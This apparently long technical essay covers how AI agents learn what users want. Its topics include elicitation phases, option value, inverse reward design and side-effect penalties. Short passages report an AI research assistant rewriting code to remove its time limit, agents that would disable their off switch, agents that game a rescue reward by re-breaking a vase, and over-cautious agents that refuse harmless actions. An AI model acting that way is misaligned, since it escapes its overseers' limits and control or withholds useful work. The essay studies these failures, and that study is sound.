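Shah and his co-authors argued that it does not work to alternate between the two modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting. They considered this compromise because people often suggested it. While the acting module is in control, it plans as if it will get no more information. In the pie example, it would choose a filling at random and begin baking. If its turn happened to end just after the crust was ready, the question would come at the right time by luck. If its turn were longer, the robot would already have added the filling.

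Perrault and Boutilier's controller also alternates, but its two parts share some information. It judges a question by how much the answer would improve its heating policy, which addresses Shah's complaint about irrelevant questions. But it chooses its heating actions from a 24-hour plan that ignores future questions, so it would never cool the house slightly just to find out whether the resident minds. Perrault and Boutilier consider this acceptable for heating, where a controller would gain little by changing its actions to set up a better question. They expect their method to perform badly in problems like their extreme example, where the agent has to go far out of its way before it can ask anything useful.

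### The measured price of committing early

Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much is lost by separating learning from acting in a simple bandit problem. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) give the example of a company choosing between two website layouts. The usual method, which they call an explore-then-commit strategy, is to show both layouts equally often for a while and then use the more profitable one for the rest of the month. A fully sequential strategy can switch between the layouts at any time.

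Each time the company shows a layout, it earns a random amount with a variance of 1. The average earnings of the two layouts differ by Δ, and the company makes T choices in total. Regret is the expected amount it loses compared with always showing the better layout. When T is very large, the lowest achievable regret is about log(T)/Δ multiplied by the following constants:

| | Fully sequential | Explore, then commit when the data are clear enough | Explore for a fixed time, then commit |
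|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows Δ | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Company does not know Δ | 2 | 4 | No workable fixed time |

Committing therefore doubles the regret, whether or not the company knows the size of the difference. When Δ is unknown, the factor of 4 comes from the number of trials needed before committing. A wrong commitment could lose about ΔT over the rest of the month, so the company needs to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1/T first, which takes about 8 log(T)/Δ² trials. Half of those trials use the worse layout, at an average loss of Δ each, which gives 4 log(T)/Δ. A fully sequential strategy can start favouring the better-looking layout sooner, because it can still switch if the results disappoint.

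Twice the regret can still be small. With 10,000 choices and a difference Δ of 0.5 that the agent doesn't know in advance, the formulas give a regret of about 37 for the best fully sequential strategy and 74 for the best explore-then-commit strategy. Choosing a layout by coin toss every time would give a regret of 2,500. The first two figures are approximate, since the formulas become exact only as the number of choices grows without limit.

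The doubling also depends on how the company explores. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the bounds and notes that they hold only if there are restrictions on which option the company tries during exploration. Garivier and colleagues have it try both equally often. If it could choose freely, a fully sequential strategy would count as an exploration phase that never ends, so it would no longer be distinct from a strategy that explores first and then commits.

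A second round of exploration can remove the penalty. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) presents a strategy with two exploration phases and two exploitation phases, and proves that its regret matches that of the best fully sequential strategies as T grows. This does not contradict Shah's objection to taking turns, because one algorithm controls all four phases and every trial of an option both earns a reward and provides information about it. Shah's acting module may have no such opportunity to learn from its work, and it does not plan for the learning module's next turn.

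Elicitation differs from a bandit problem in the same way. An agent that learns about the user only from answers, not from its own actions, gains no information by starting work early. The bandit result applies more directly to an agent that learns from how people react, such as one that adjusts the heating and sees whether the resident changes it back. The bandit result also assumes that the company can go back to the other layout and lose only some earnings in the meantime, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder may not be able to restore it.

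### Arguments for keeping the phases apart

The main practical objection to assistance is that finding the best policy can take far too much computation. On TalkRL, Shah acknowledged that the paper describes what an optimal agent would do but does not explain how to build one. The agent would have to track the probability of every reward function the person might have and update all of these probabilities whenever the person acted. It would also have to consider how each of its actions might affect what it learns later. This makes the problem a POMDP, and even small POMDPs are often too hard to solve exactly.

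The supplement to the heating paper shows how to turn the controller's problem into a POMDP by copying every state for each possible reward function. If rewards can take any value in a range, the number of copies is infinite. If the quality of an answer depends on the user's experience, the state must also include the relevant history, which makes the calculation harder still. For example, if accuracy depends on the last 50 states, the POMDP must record all 50. Separating the asking and acting phases lets the planner use average rewards in an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve.

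Laidlaw and colleagues report that most early work on assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. Their own method handles a much larger set.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* describes the difficulty more exactly for a human and an assistant who work together repeatedly. In each round, the human knows what they currently want and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then acts too. Afterwards, both learn how much reward they received. There is no separate phase for asking about preferences, so the assistant has to learn what the human's actions mean from the results.

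A policy for the human assigns an action to each possible preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each human action. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper proves that the most an efficient method can guarantee is a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

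The same paper gives methods that approach this 63% benchmark. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round is at most T^(−1/4) after T rounds, or about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the human and the assistant first agree on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, that bound drops to T^(−1/2), or about 0.01. So some early coordination helps even here, since agreeing on a code is a small version of communicating first and acting later.

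These guarantees hold only if the human follows a particular algorithm and rarely changes policy, so that the assistant can keep up. Ordinary users are unlikely to do this. The guarantees also allow preferences to change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does, which would be a different problem.

The 63% limit applies to the worst case, and a designer may know enough about a particular task to do much better, so the limit is not a direct argument for asking first. A system that asks first can also do far worse than the best policy, as the robot that waited for Alice did. Still, a designer may reasonably choose a simpler method that reliably finds a good plan over a better design whose best plan nobody can compute.

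A separate elicitation phase is also easier to check. When it ends, the system has an estimate of what the user wants but has not yet changed anything, so the user can still correct the estimate or the proposed plan. An assistive agent keeps revising its estimate while it works, so by the time someone notices a mistake, the agent may already have acted on it. Designers could have the agent pause periodically for review, but they would then need to decide which actions should wait. The check is only useful if people can understand the estimate. A user can probably understand a list of preferred temperatures and prices, but not the millions of numbers in a neural network.

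## Acting while the objective is still uncertain

An agent rarely learns everything it needs to know by asking questions. The prenatal program stopped once its expected loss was low, while it was still unsure of the patient's exact utilities, and an agent on a long job will face choices that no question covered. Standard decision theory gives an agent in that position less reason for caution than many people would expect. The agent has reason to be careful with things it does not understand only if it expects to learn more later or its designers have made it averse to bad outcomes.

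### Averaging over the possible rewards

The reason is Perrault and Boutilier's result, mentioned earlier, that an agent that maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more can plan as if the average rewards were the true ones.

The proof is short. In Regan and Boutilier's notation, a policy's value is r · f, where r lists the rewards and f the policy's expected action frequencies. The agent doesn't know r, but f is the same whatever r turns out to be, because the agent cannot react to something it never observes. Therefore

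E[r · f] = E[r] · f

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy when each reward equals its average. The equality holds for every policy, so the same policy is best whether the rewards are uncertain or fixed at their averages. This is true even when the rewards are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Deleting the folder on the user's disk has an average reward of 5, but one user in twenty loses 90. The agent would treat this folder exactly like one whose deletion is worth 5 to every user. A human assistant would probably hesitate before deleting the first folder.

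Averaging gives some protection. An agent that acted on the single most likely preference would delete the files whenever p was below 50%, while an agent that averages would delete them only when p was below 10%. But the width of the distribution makes no difference once the agent has taken the average.

### Keeping an option open

The proof fails if the agent can learn something and change its actions in response. The agent can then delete the files of users who don't care about them and keep the files of those who do, so f depends on r.

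Suppose the user cannot be reached until tomorrow, and deleting the files then is worth 9 instead of 10 if the user doesn't care about them. The loss if the user does care is still 90. With p at 5%, the agent's options are:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 |
| Wait, ask tomorrow, and delete only if the user agrees | 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 |
| Wait, then delete without asking | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 90 = 4.05 |
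| Leave the files for good | 0 |

Waiting for the answer is the best plan by a wide margin, even though this agent is not risk-averse and only compares averages. The third row shows that the whole advantage comes from the answer, not the delay.

Economists worked out this reasoning for land development, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Once a valley is under a reservoir, nobody can restore the wilderness, but a preserved valley can still be flooded later. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

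Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give a precise definition of the effect. Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later. Let x* be the best first choice for someone who expects an informative signal before choosing again, and x** the best first choice for someone who expects a less informative one. The irreversibility effect holds if

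|x* − x̂| ≤ |x** − x̂|

The prospect of learning more never makes the first choice less flexible. According to Narain and colleagues, the 1974 papers established this for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits proportional to the amount invested, even when waiting has a cost. They also show that the effect is separate from risk aversion.

Some choices are a matter of degree, such as whether the agent deletes a tenth of the folder or half of it. Later economists argued that the irreversibility effect often fails for such choices when benefits are not proportional. Narain and colleagues reply that the conditions in some of this work are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so the effect can hold even when they are not met. They regard the true exceptions as rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one, which arises when people strongly prefer their benefits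 to be spread evenly over time. For example, a household that will soon learn the size of a repair bill can plan how to pay it, so it may save less today than a household that won't learn the size until the bill is due. Deleting a whole folder is an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result applies.

The prospect of an answer is also worth less than the answer itself. Once the agent has decided to wait, tomorrow's answer is worth 4.5, the difference between 8.55 and 4.05. The possibility of asking tomorrow adds only 3.55 to today's decision, because the agent could instead delete now for 5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the overall decision, and shows that this value of information sets a bound on option value.

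An agent in a strict acting phase doesn't get this benefit, so it deletes the files today. This is a practical reason to tell an agent when someone will be available, even if its designers want it to ask most of its questions at the start.

### When waiting loses

Waiting is not always better, and the file example shows several ways in which it can lose.

The harm from delay may outweigh the benefit of waiting. With p at 5%, waiting is better only if deleting the files tomorrow is still worth more than about 5.3 to a user who doesn't care about them. It probably won't be worth that much if the user needs the space for a presentation this afternoon.

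The user may never reply. If the probability of a reply tomorrow is q, waiting gains 4.5q and loses 0.95 on average, so it is worthwhile only if q is above about 21%. An agent whose user has ignored its last twenty messages should not expect a reply to the next one. Even if a reply is certain, the agent does better to delete at once when p is below 1/91, or about 1.1%.

Suppose instead that the action is reversible because the agent can move the files to a recycle bin, where a user who cares will notice and restore them at a loss of 1. Moving them now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45, which is more than waiting is worth. This assumes that the user notices before the bin is emptied and that the agent knows which of its actions it can undo. An agent that is still learning how its environment works may not know this.

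Doing nothing may also cause irreversible harm. Suppose that unless the agent frees some space, the disk will fill up tonight, and a program that has been running for a week will crash and lose results worth 40. Deleting the folder now is still worth 5, while waiting to ask is worth 8.55 − 40 = −31.45. The agent should delete the files even if there is a 40% chance that the user wants them, because the expected loss would then be 30 from deleting and 34.6 from waiting.

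Pollution control involves the same trade-off. A government that waits for better evidence before building a treatment plant avoids spending money it could not recover, but the damage to a lake in the meantime may be permanent. Building and waiting each rule out some later options, so we can't use the argument for flexibility to choose between them until someone has estimated both losses. An agent that treats inaction as the safe choice has skipped that step. In the disk example, the best plan may be a third option, copying the folder to another drive, which would save both the files and the week's results.

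### Planning for the worst plausible reward

When nobody will be available to answer the agent's questions, option value gives it no reason for caution. Its designers can still make it cautious by having it give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a well-known method of this kind for cases where the designer's reward function may leave something out.

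In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She never thinks about lava, so the function doesn't assign it a meaningful reward. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive straight through lava.

Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w for a candidate for her true weights, the robot's belief after seeing w̃ is

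P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ lists the average feature counts of the routes that Alice's function produces in the training environment. A candidate w gains probability if those routes score well under it. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function Alice could have written, so a candidate gains no probability if all routes score highly under it. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

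The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero for every reward function the designer could have written, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and the normalizing constant Z. The robot becomes fairly sure about the weights on grass and dirt, but its belief about the weight on lava doesn't change.

Calculating Z exactly would require the robot to solve a planning problem for each possible reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions. In the other, the robot infers the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's function produces in training.

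This belief alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot considers weights of −2, 0 and +2 for lava equally likely, and a shortcut across one lava square avoids a detour that would lower its reward by 0.5. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, just like one that never considered lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with the average would discard the uncertainty they had calculated. They therefore draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Relative to the detour, the shortcut's worst case is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the robot takes the detour.

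There are two ways to calculate the worst case:

- **Over the whole route:** choose the route ξ that maximises the minimum over w of w · φ(ξ).
- **At each step:** choose the route that maximises the sum, over its states s, of the minimum over w of w · φ(s).

The step-by-step method is more pessimistic than the whole-route method because each step can have a different worst case. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One sampled set of weights values lava at −5 and ice at +3, and another reverses these values. The whole route scores −2 under either set, but the step-by-step method counts −5 for each square, giving −10. Regan and Boutilier ruled out this kind of switching between sets because it exaggerates the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it made their robot considerably more reliable, probably because their sample was small. The step-by-step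 method only needs some set in the sample to give lava a low value, whereas the whole-route method needs a single set that gives every dangerous terrain a low value.

### Worse than what?

Adding a constant to all the scores under one reward function does not change which action is best under that function, but it can change which case is worst. Such a shift can therefore change the action that worst-case planning chooses, but not the one that averaging chooses. In the file example, the worst case is −90 for deleting and 0 for leaving, so the agent leaves the files. If scores are measured relative to deletion instead, deleting scores 0 for every user, and leaving scores −10 or +90. The worst case for leaving is now −10, so the agent deletes the files, although nobody's preferences have changed.

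Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the problem arises here because the evidence from training fixes only how options compare with each other. Two sampled reward functions can agree on every comparison and still give different absolute scores, so the robot needs a common reference point before it takes the minimum over them. This could be its starting position, which tends to keep it in place when it is very uncertain, or the average behaviour from training, which makes it fall back on roughly what Alice's function produced there. The training reference worked best in the team's preliminary tests, a result they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

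Minimax regret avoids this difficulty because it compares each decision with the best alternative under the same utility function, so the constants cancel. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for safety problems, likens choosing a risk-averse policy in inverse reward design to choosing a baseline for measuring side effects. Measures of side effects also need something to compare the agent's behaviour with.

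### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot's route touched lava and compared the result with that of a robot that took the written reward function literally.

In the two simpler experiments, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. One tested whether it would avoid lava that the designer had not mentioned. The other gave it two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A literal robot could mistake the lava for the target. The cautious robot had no evidence about which sensor Alice cared about, so it headed for a target that both sensors detected. In both experiments, the cautious robot touched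 lava much less often than the literal one.

The harder experiments removed the lava feature and gave the robot only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 observations of these three terrains. The cautious robot did about as well with this function as in the simpler experiments, even though neither the robot nor its designer had a concept of lava.

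In the other version, a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse. A map had a fair chance of containing at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled as a target, and the label left out much of what made that square unusual. This matters outside Lavaland because many systems interpret their sensor data before they evaluate it, and a robot can only be uncertain about differences that remain in its features.

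The experiments are small, and the simulated designer made only simple, independent errors. The method also assumes that the candidates include the true reward function or something close to it. If they don't, a cautious choice among them may not be safe.

### Can a cautious agent still get anything done?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their own method, which makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things such as lava, would also make it avoid a giant pot of gold. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more possible reward functions, because for almost any action, someone can imagine a person who would hate it. If doing nothing is the reference point and always scores 0, an agent that considers a broad enough set of reward functions will never act, even when doing nothing is the harmful choice, as with the full disk.

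Expected utility also already accounts for bad outcomes. The −90 in the file example is meant to measure how much the user would mind, and utilities measured with standard gambles reflect the person's own attitude to risk, so an extra penalty may count the same loss twice. This argument is strong when the agent has good estimates of the probabilities and losses. It is weaker in the lava example, where the probabilities come from a starting belief that nobody has checked. If those probabilities are arbitrary, the expected utility calculated from them is too.

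Designers can make the agent less cautious by having it sample fewer possible users, because the worst case in a small sample may be milder than the worst imaginable one. If p is 5% and the agent draws ten possible users, there is a 60% chance that none of them cares about the files, in which case it deletes them. If it draws 50, the chance falls to 8%. Hadfield-Menell's thesis notes that the minimum of a sample lies around a low percentile of the distribution, which connects the method to value-at-risk, a measure from finance. Two agents with the same beliefs and sample size may still act differently by chance.

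*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also tries a rule that subtracts the variance, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, from the average reward. Deleting the files has an average reward of 5 and a variance of 475. With a coefficient of 0.02, the score is 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, so the agent leaves them. At p = 1%, the score is about 7 and the agent deletes them. The agent stops deleting when p reaches about 3.4%, compared with 10% for an agent that only averages. An agent that considers every possible user's worst case never deletes.

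However, the variance rule does not solve the pot-of-gold problem. An action with a 5% chance of gaining 100 and no chance of losing anything also has an average of 5 and a variance of 475. The agent refuses it for the same reason it refuses to delete the files, even though nobody could be worse off.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that methods that plan for the worst case are often too conservative, and proposes an adjustable discount instead. The agent gives less weight to a reward when its own value estimates disagree or when human raters disagree about it. Singha reports that this reduced exploitation of flawed rewards by up to 93.6%, with competitive performance when the reward was well specified. The tests used grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated human raters. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be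 wrong where the agent or the raters are uncertain, so it offers little protection against mistakes that both are confident about.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took up this idea with a system that asks the designer to compare reward functions, picking the comparisons that should reveal most about the true reward. It did substantially better in test environments than inverse reward design without questions.

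An agent also gives up much less by being cautious if it can ask questions. If it leaves the old files alone forever because some user might want them, it gives up an expected 5. If it leaves them alone only until tomorrow and then asks, it expects 8.55. A robot that stops at the edge of something unfamiliar and reports it also loses some time, but it can still collect the gold if Alice says the unfamiliar thing is gold.

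But the question has to concern the unfamiliar thing. Two reward functions that differ only in their weight on lava produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the robot would learn nothing about what Alice wants from her choice between them for that map. If she answers all the robot's questions before it leaves the training environment, someone must already have thought of lava. A robot that can still ask when it reaches the lava only has to notice that the ground looks different.

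## Side effects on things nobody was asked about

Alice left lava out of her reward function because she didn't expect any. People also leave out things they see every day. Someone who sends a robot to the hall for a parcel rarely adds that it shouldn't break the vase by the door. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that such preferences are easy to forget because the world already satisfies them.

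### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change the agent makes to something its stated objective does not mention but the user may care about. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space by deleting old videos. The agent deletes the right videos, but this breaks a slideshow that used them and that the user never mentioned.

Other failures can do as much damage but have different remedies. If the agent takes "old" to mean more than a month when the user meant more than five years, it has misunderstood the stated goal, and asking about the goal would have prevented the error. If it mistypes a path and deletes the user's music too, the failure is one of skill, as with the two coding agents described earlier. Better testing would help with that, but asking about preferences wouldn't. In the slideshow case, the agent understood the request and carried it out competently, so neither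 asking about the goal nor better testing would have helped.

Some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. The first robot could have gone around the vase, but the second has to break the eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would therefore stop the second robot from making the omelette.

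### Why capability makes the problem worse

A robot that can only vacuum has few ways to upset anyone. A more capable agent can change more things, and the number of situations it can bring about grows much faster than the number of things it can change. Twenty features with two possible values each, such as a door that is open or closed, allow about a million states, and forty allow about a trillion.

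Forty questions are not enough when the answer about one feature depends on another. A user with a cat, for example, may not mind open interior doors as long as the front door is closed. Forty features form 780 pairs, and some preferences depend on three or more features at once.

Capable agents can also do things that nobody thought of when writing the questions. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes a research assistant that tried to remove its strict time limit by rewriting the code. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), agents that build their own tools expand the range of possible actions without any human effort. A questionnaire written before those tools existed would not cover them.

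A capable agent may also know more about what people usually want. It can tell without asking that most people don't want their vases broken, but such general knowledge helps much less in judging whether a particular user still needs a particular slideshow.

### Side effects of learning

Finding out what a person wants can have side effects too:

- **Trial actions.** A heating controller lets the bedroom cool to 14°C to see whether the resident turns the heating up, and the resident's baby wakes up cold.
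- **Interruptions.** The controller asks about the temperature at three in the morning and wakes the resident.
- **Intrusive observation.** A tidying agent reads the user's private letters to estimate which files matter.

Reading the letters is a problem for the earlier definition of an elicitation phase, in which the agent changes nothing except its information. It leaves every file unchanged, but the user loses some privacy, so an agent can cause harm before its acting phase begins. Trial actions also risk ending in a trap, a state from which no later action can recover what was lost.

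### Asking only about what a good plan would change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, developed a method that interrupts the user just once. The agent describes its environment as a list of features and sorts them into three groups. It may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It does not know whether the user minds changes to the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user gives permission.

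In the earlier notation, the agent chooses the action frequencies f that maximize r · f. It must set f(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The result is the best plan with no unapproved side effects.

The agent then works out which features are worth asking about:

1. Treat all the unknown features as free and find the best plan.
2. List the unknown features that this plan changes.
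3. Lock some of the listed features, find the best plan again, and add any new features it changes to the list.
4. Repeat until the list stops growing and every combination of locks on it has an answer. Skip a combination if an earlier plan, found with fewer locks, already respects it.

In the researchers' example, a robot has to turn off a switch. Its quickest route crosses a clean carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the robot can open a door and either move one of two boxes or walk around them. It never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan would change them. Four features remain, with 16 possible combinations of locks, and the shortcut in step 4 eliminates 11 of these.

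The robot may still have more relevant features than it can ask about. The researchers limit it to k features and choose them by minimax regret:

MR(Q) = max over π′ of [ V(π′) − V(best plan that changes only features in both Q and π′) ]

Here Q is the set of features in the question, V is a plan's value, and π′ ranges over the plans found above that change at most k unknown features. The formula gives the most the robot could lose by asking about Q and not about some other set. The values below, and the long detour, are invented to show how this works:

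| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past the first box | First box, door | 8 |
| Past the second box | Second box, door | 7 |
| Around the boxes | Door | 5 |
| Long detour | None | 0 |

If the robot may ask about two features, it should choose the carpet and the door. The worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed both the door and the first box. The robot then takes the route worth 5 instead of the one worth 8, a regret of 3. If it asked about the first box and the door, its regret could be 10, because the user might object to both but not mind a dirty carpet.

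Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. The left column and the top row had no carpets, so the robot always had a safe path. The method found a question with the lowest possible regret in every case the researchers could check by exhaustive search, and it was much faster than that search. A simpler method that added features greedily did about as well for short questions. Its disadvantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all the features, even a random selection worked well.

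The method handles the carpet well because the carpet is on the robot's list, but the robot cannot ask about something its model leaves out. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent plans to push a box across a room without considering the rug, and dirties it. The agent has no reason to ask, because its model predicts no effect on the rug.

The 2018 method also needs a safe plan to start from. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), drops this requirement. The robot asks as few questions as possible, on average, to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

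Agents without such a procedure may not learn to ask by themselves. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small tool-using agents on examples of actions they should not take. None of the trained agents had learned to ask when tested on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. The researchers conclude, in line with earlier work, that learning what not to do is not enough and that an agent needs positive examples of asking.

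### Penalising the loss of reachable states

Designers can also discourage side effects without any questions by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far the agent has moved from the baseline. The designer sets β so that the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette.

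The obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once it has broken one vase, it can't get back, and the penalty is already at its maximum. Breaking ninety-nine more costs it nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it certainly can. (A version with discounting gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.)

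A room in which three vases are the only things that can change has eight states. Breaking one vase makes the four states in which that vase is whole unreachable, so d is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one reachable state, and d rises to 7/8. The penalty is larger for three vases than for one, but the first vase accounts for more than half of the total. With a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking all of them would be less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which could correct this.

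The choice of baseline matters just as much:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the current state with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent can miss delayed harm unless it looks ahead |

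In one of the test grids, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. An agent using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because a state with uneaten sushi would otherwise become unreachable. It scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best possible. With either inaction baseline, it left the dish on the belt and scored close to 1.

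The inaction baseline failed in a different grid, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Stepwise inaction removed this incentive. To catch delayed harm, the agent also has to compare what would happen later if it did nothing more.

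That baseline still depends on what doing nothing means. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. The exact measure is also impractical outside small grids, since it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other state.

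### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with other goals the agent might have had. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the adjusted reward is

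PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, making widgets and keeping the floor clean, and would earn rewards of 10 and 6 on them if it did nothing now. A shortcut that spills paint lowers the second reward to 1, so the penalty before scaling is 5. Dividing by the scale of 16, the sum of the two original rewards, and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 reduces the shortcut's reward by about 0.21. The robot should take any clean route that loses less reward than that.

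The reasoning resembles option value, except that the designers are the ones who expect to learn more. They may later discover that the reward function was wrong and correct it, but the correction is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment.

The auxiliary goals did not need to resemble the true one. In a grid where the shortest route pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, an ordinary agent took that route. An agent with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals went around the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions that interfere with one goal tend to interfere with many others.

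The full method passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability passed three. The researchers attribute the difference to the baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to do equally well with both changes. Penalising gains is meant to stop the agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

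A simpler version without look-ahead failed the off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would have made the penalty 250.

Both penalties restrict what the agent does after training, but not how it trains. Turner and colleagues' simpler agent first acted at random for 4,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues phased out random actions over 9,000 episodes. In a simulated grid the crate returns to its place after each episode, but an agent that trained this way in a real house would break many vases.

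Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. They note that the original requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set λ, and offers no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version uses scores from several weaker models and raises λ after a harmful action. In a text-based game, it reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. The adjustment depends on noticing harm after it has happened, and they say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

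A penalty can also make an agent less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, penalising harm to the absent team reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the requesters' success rate fell by the same amount. This problem is easier than the vase example because the designers already knew whose interests to protect. In the same study, automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

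### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Neither penalty distinguishes irreversible changes that people want from those they would hate. The state of a house before the robot arrives may provide some clues. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a carpet lies across the shortest path but has no footprints on it, so people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

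Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot observes a single state s₀ and considers every history τ of human actions that could have led to it. For each set of reward weights θ that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of those histories:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

It assumes that Alice usually chose actions that were good for her but sometimes made mistakes. It then picks the weights that best explain the state, given its starting beliefs. Finally, it multiplies the reward function Alice wrote by a tuning factor and adds the weights to the result.

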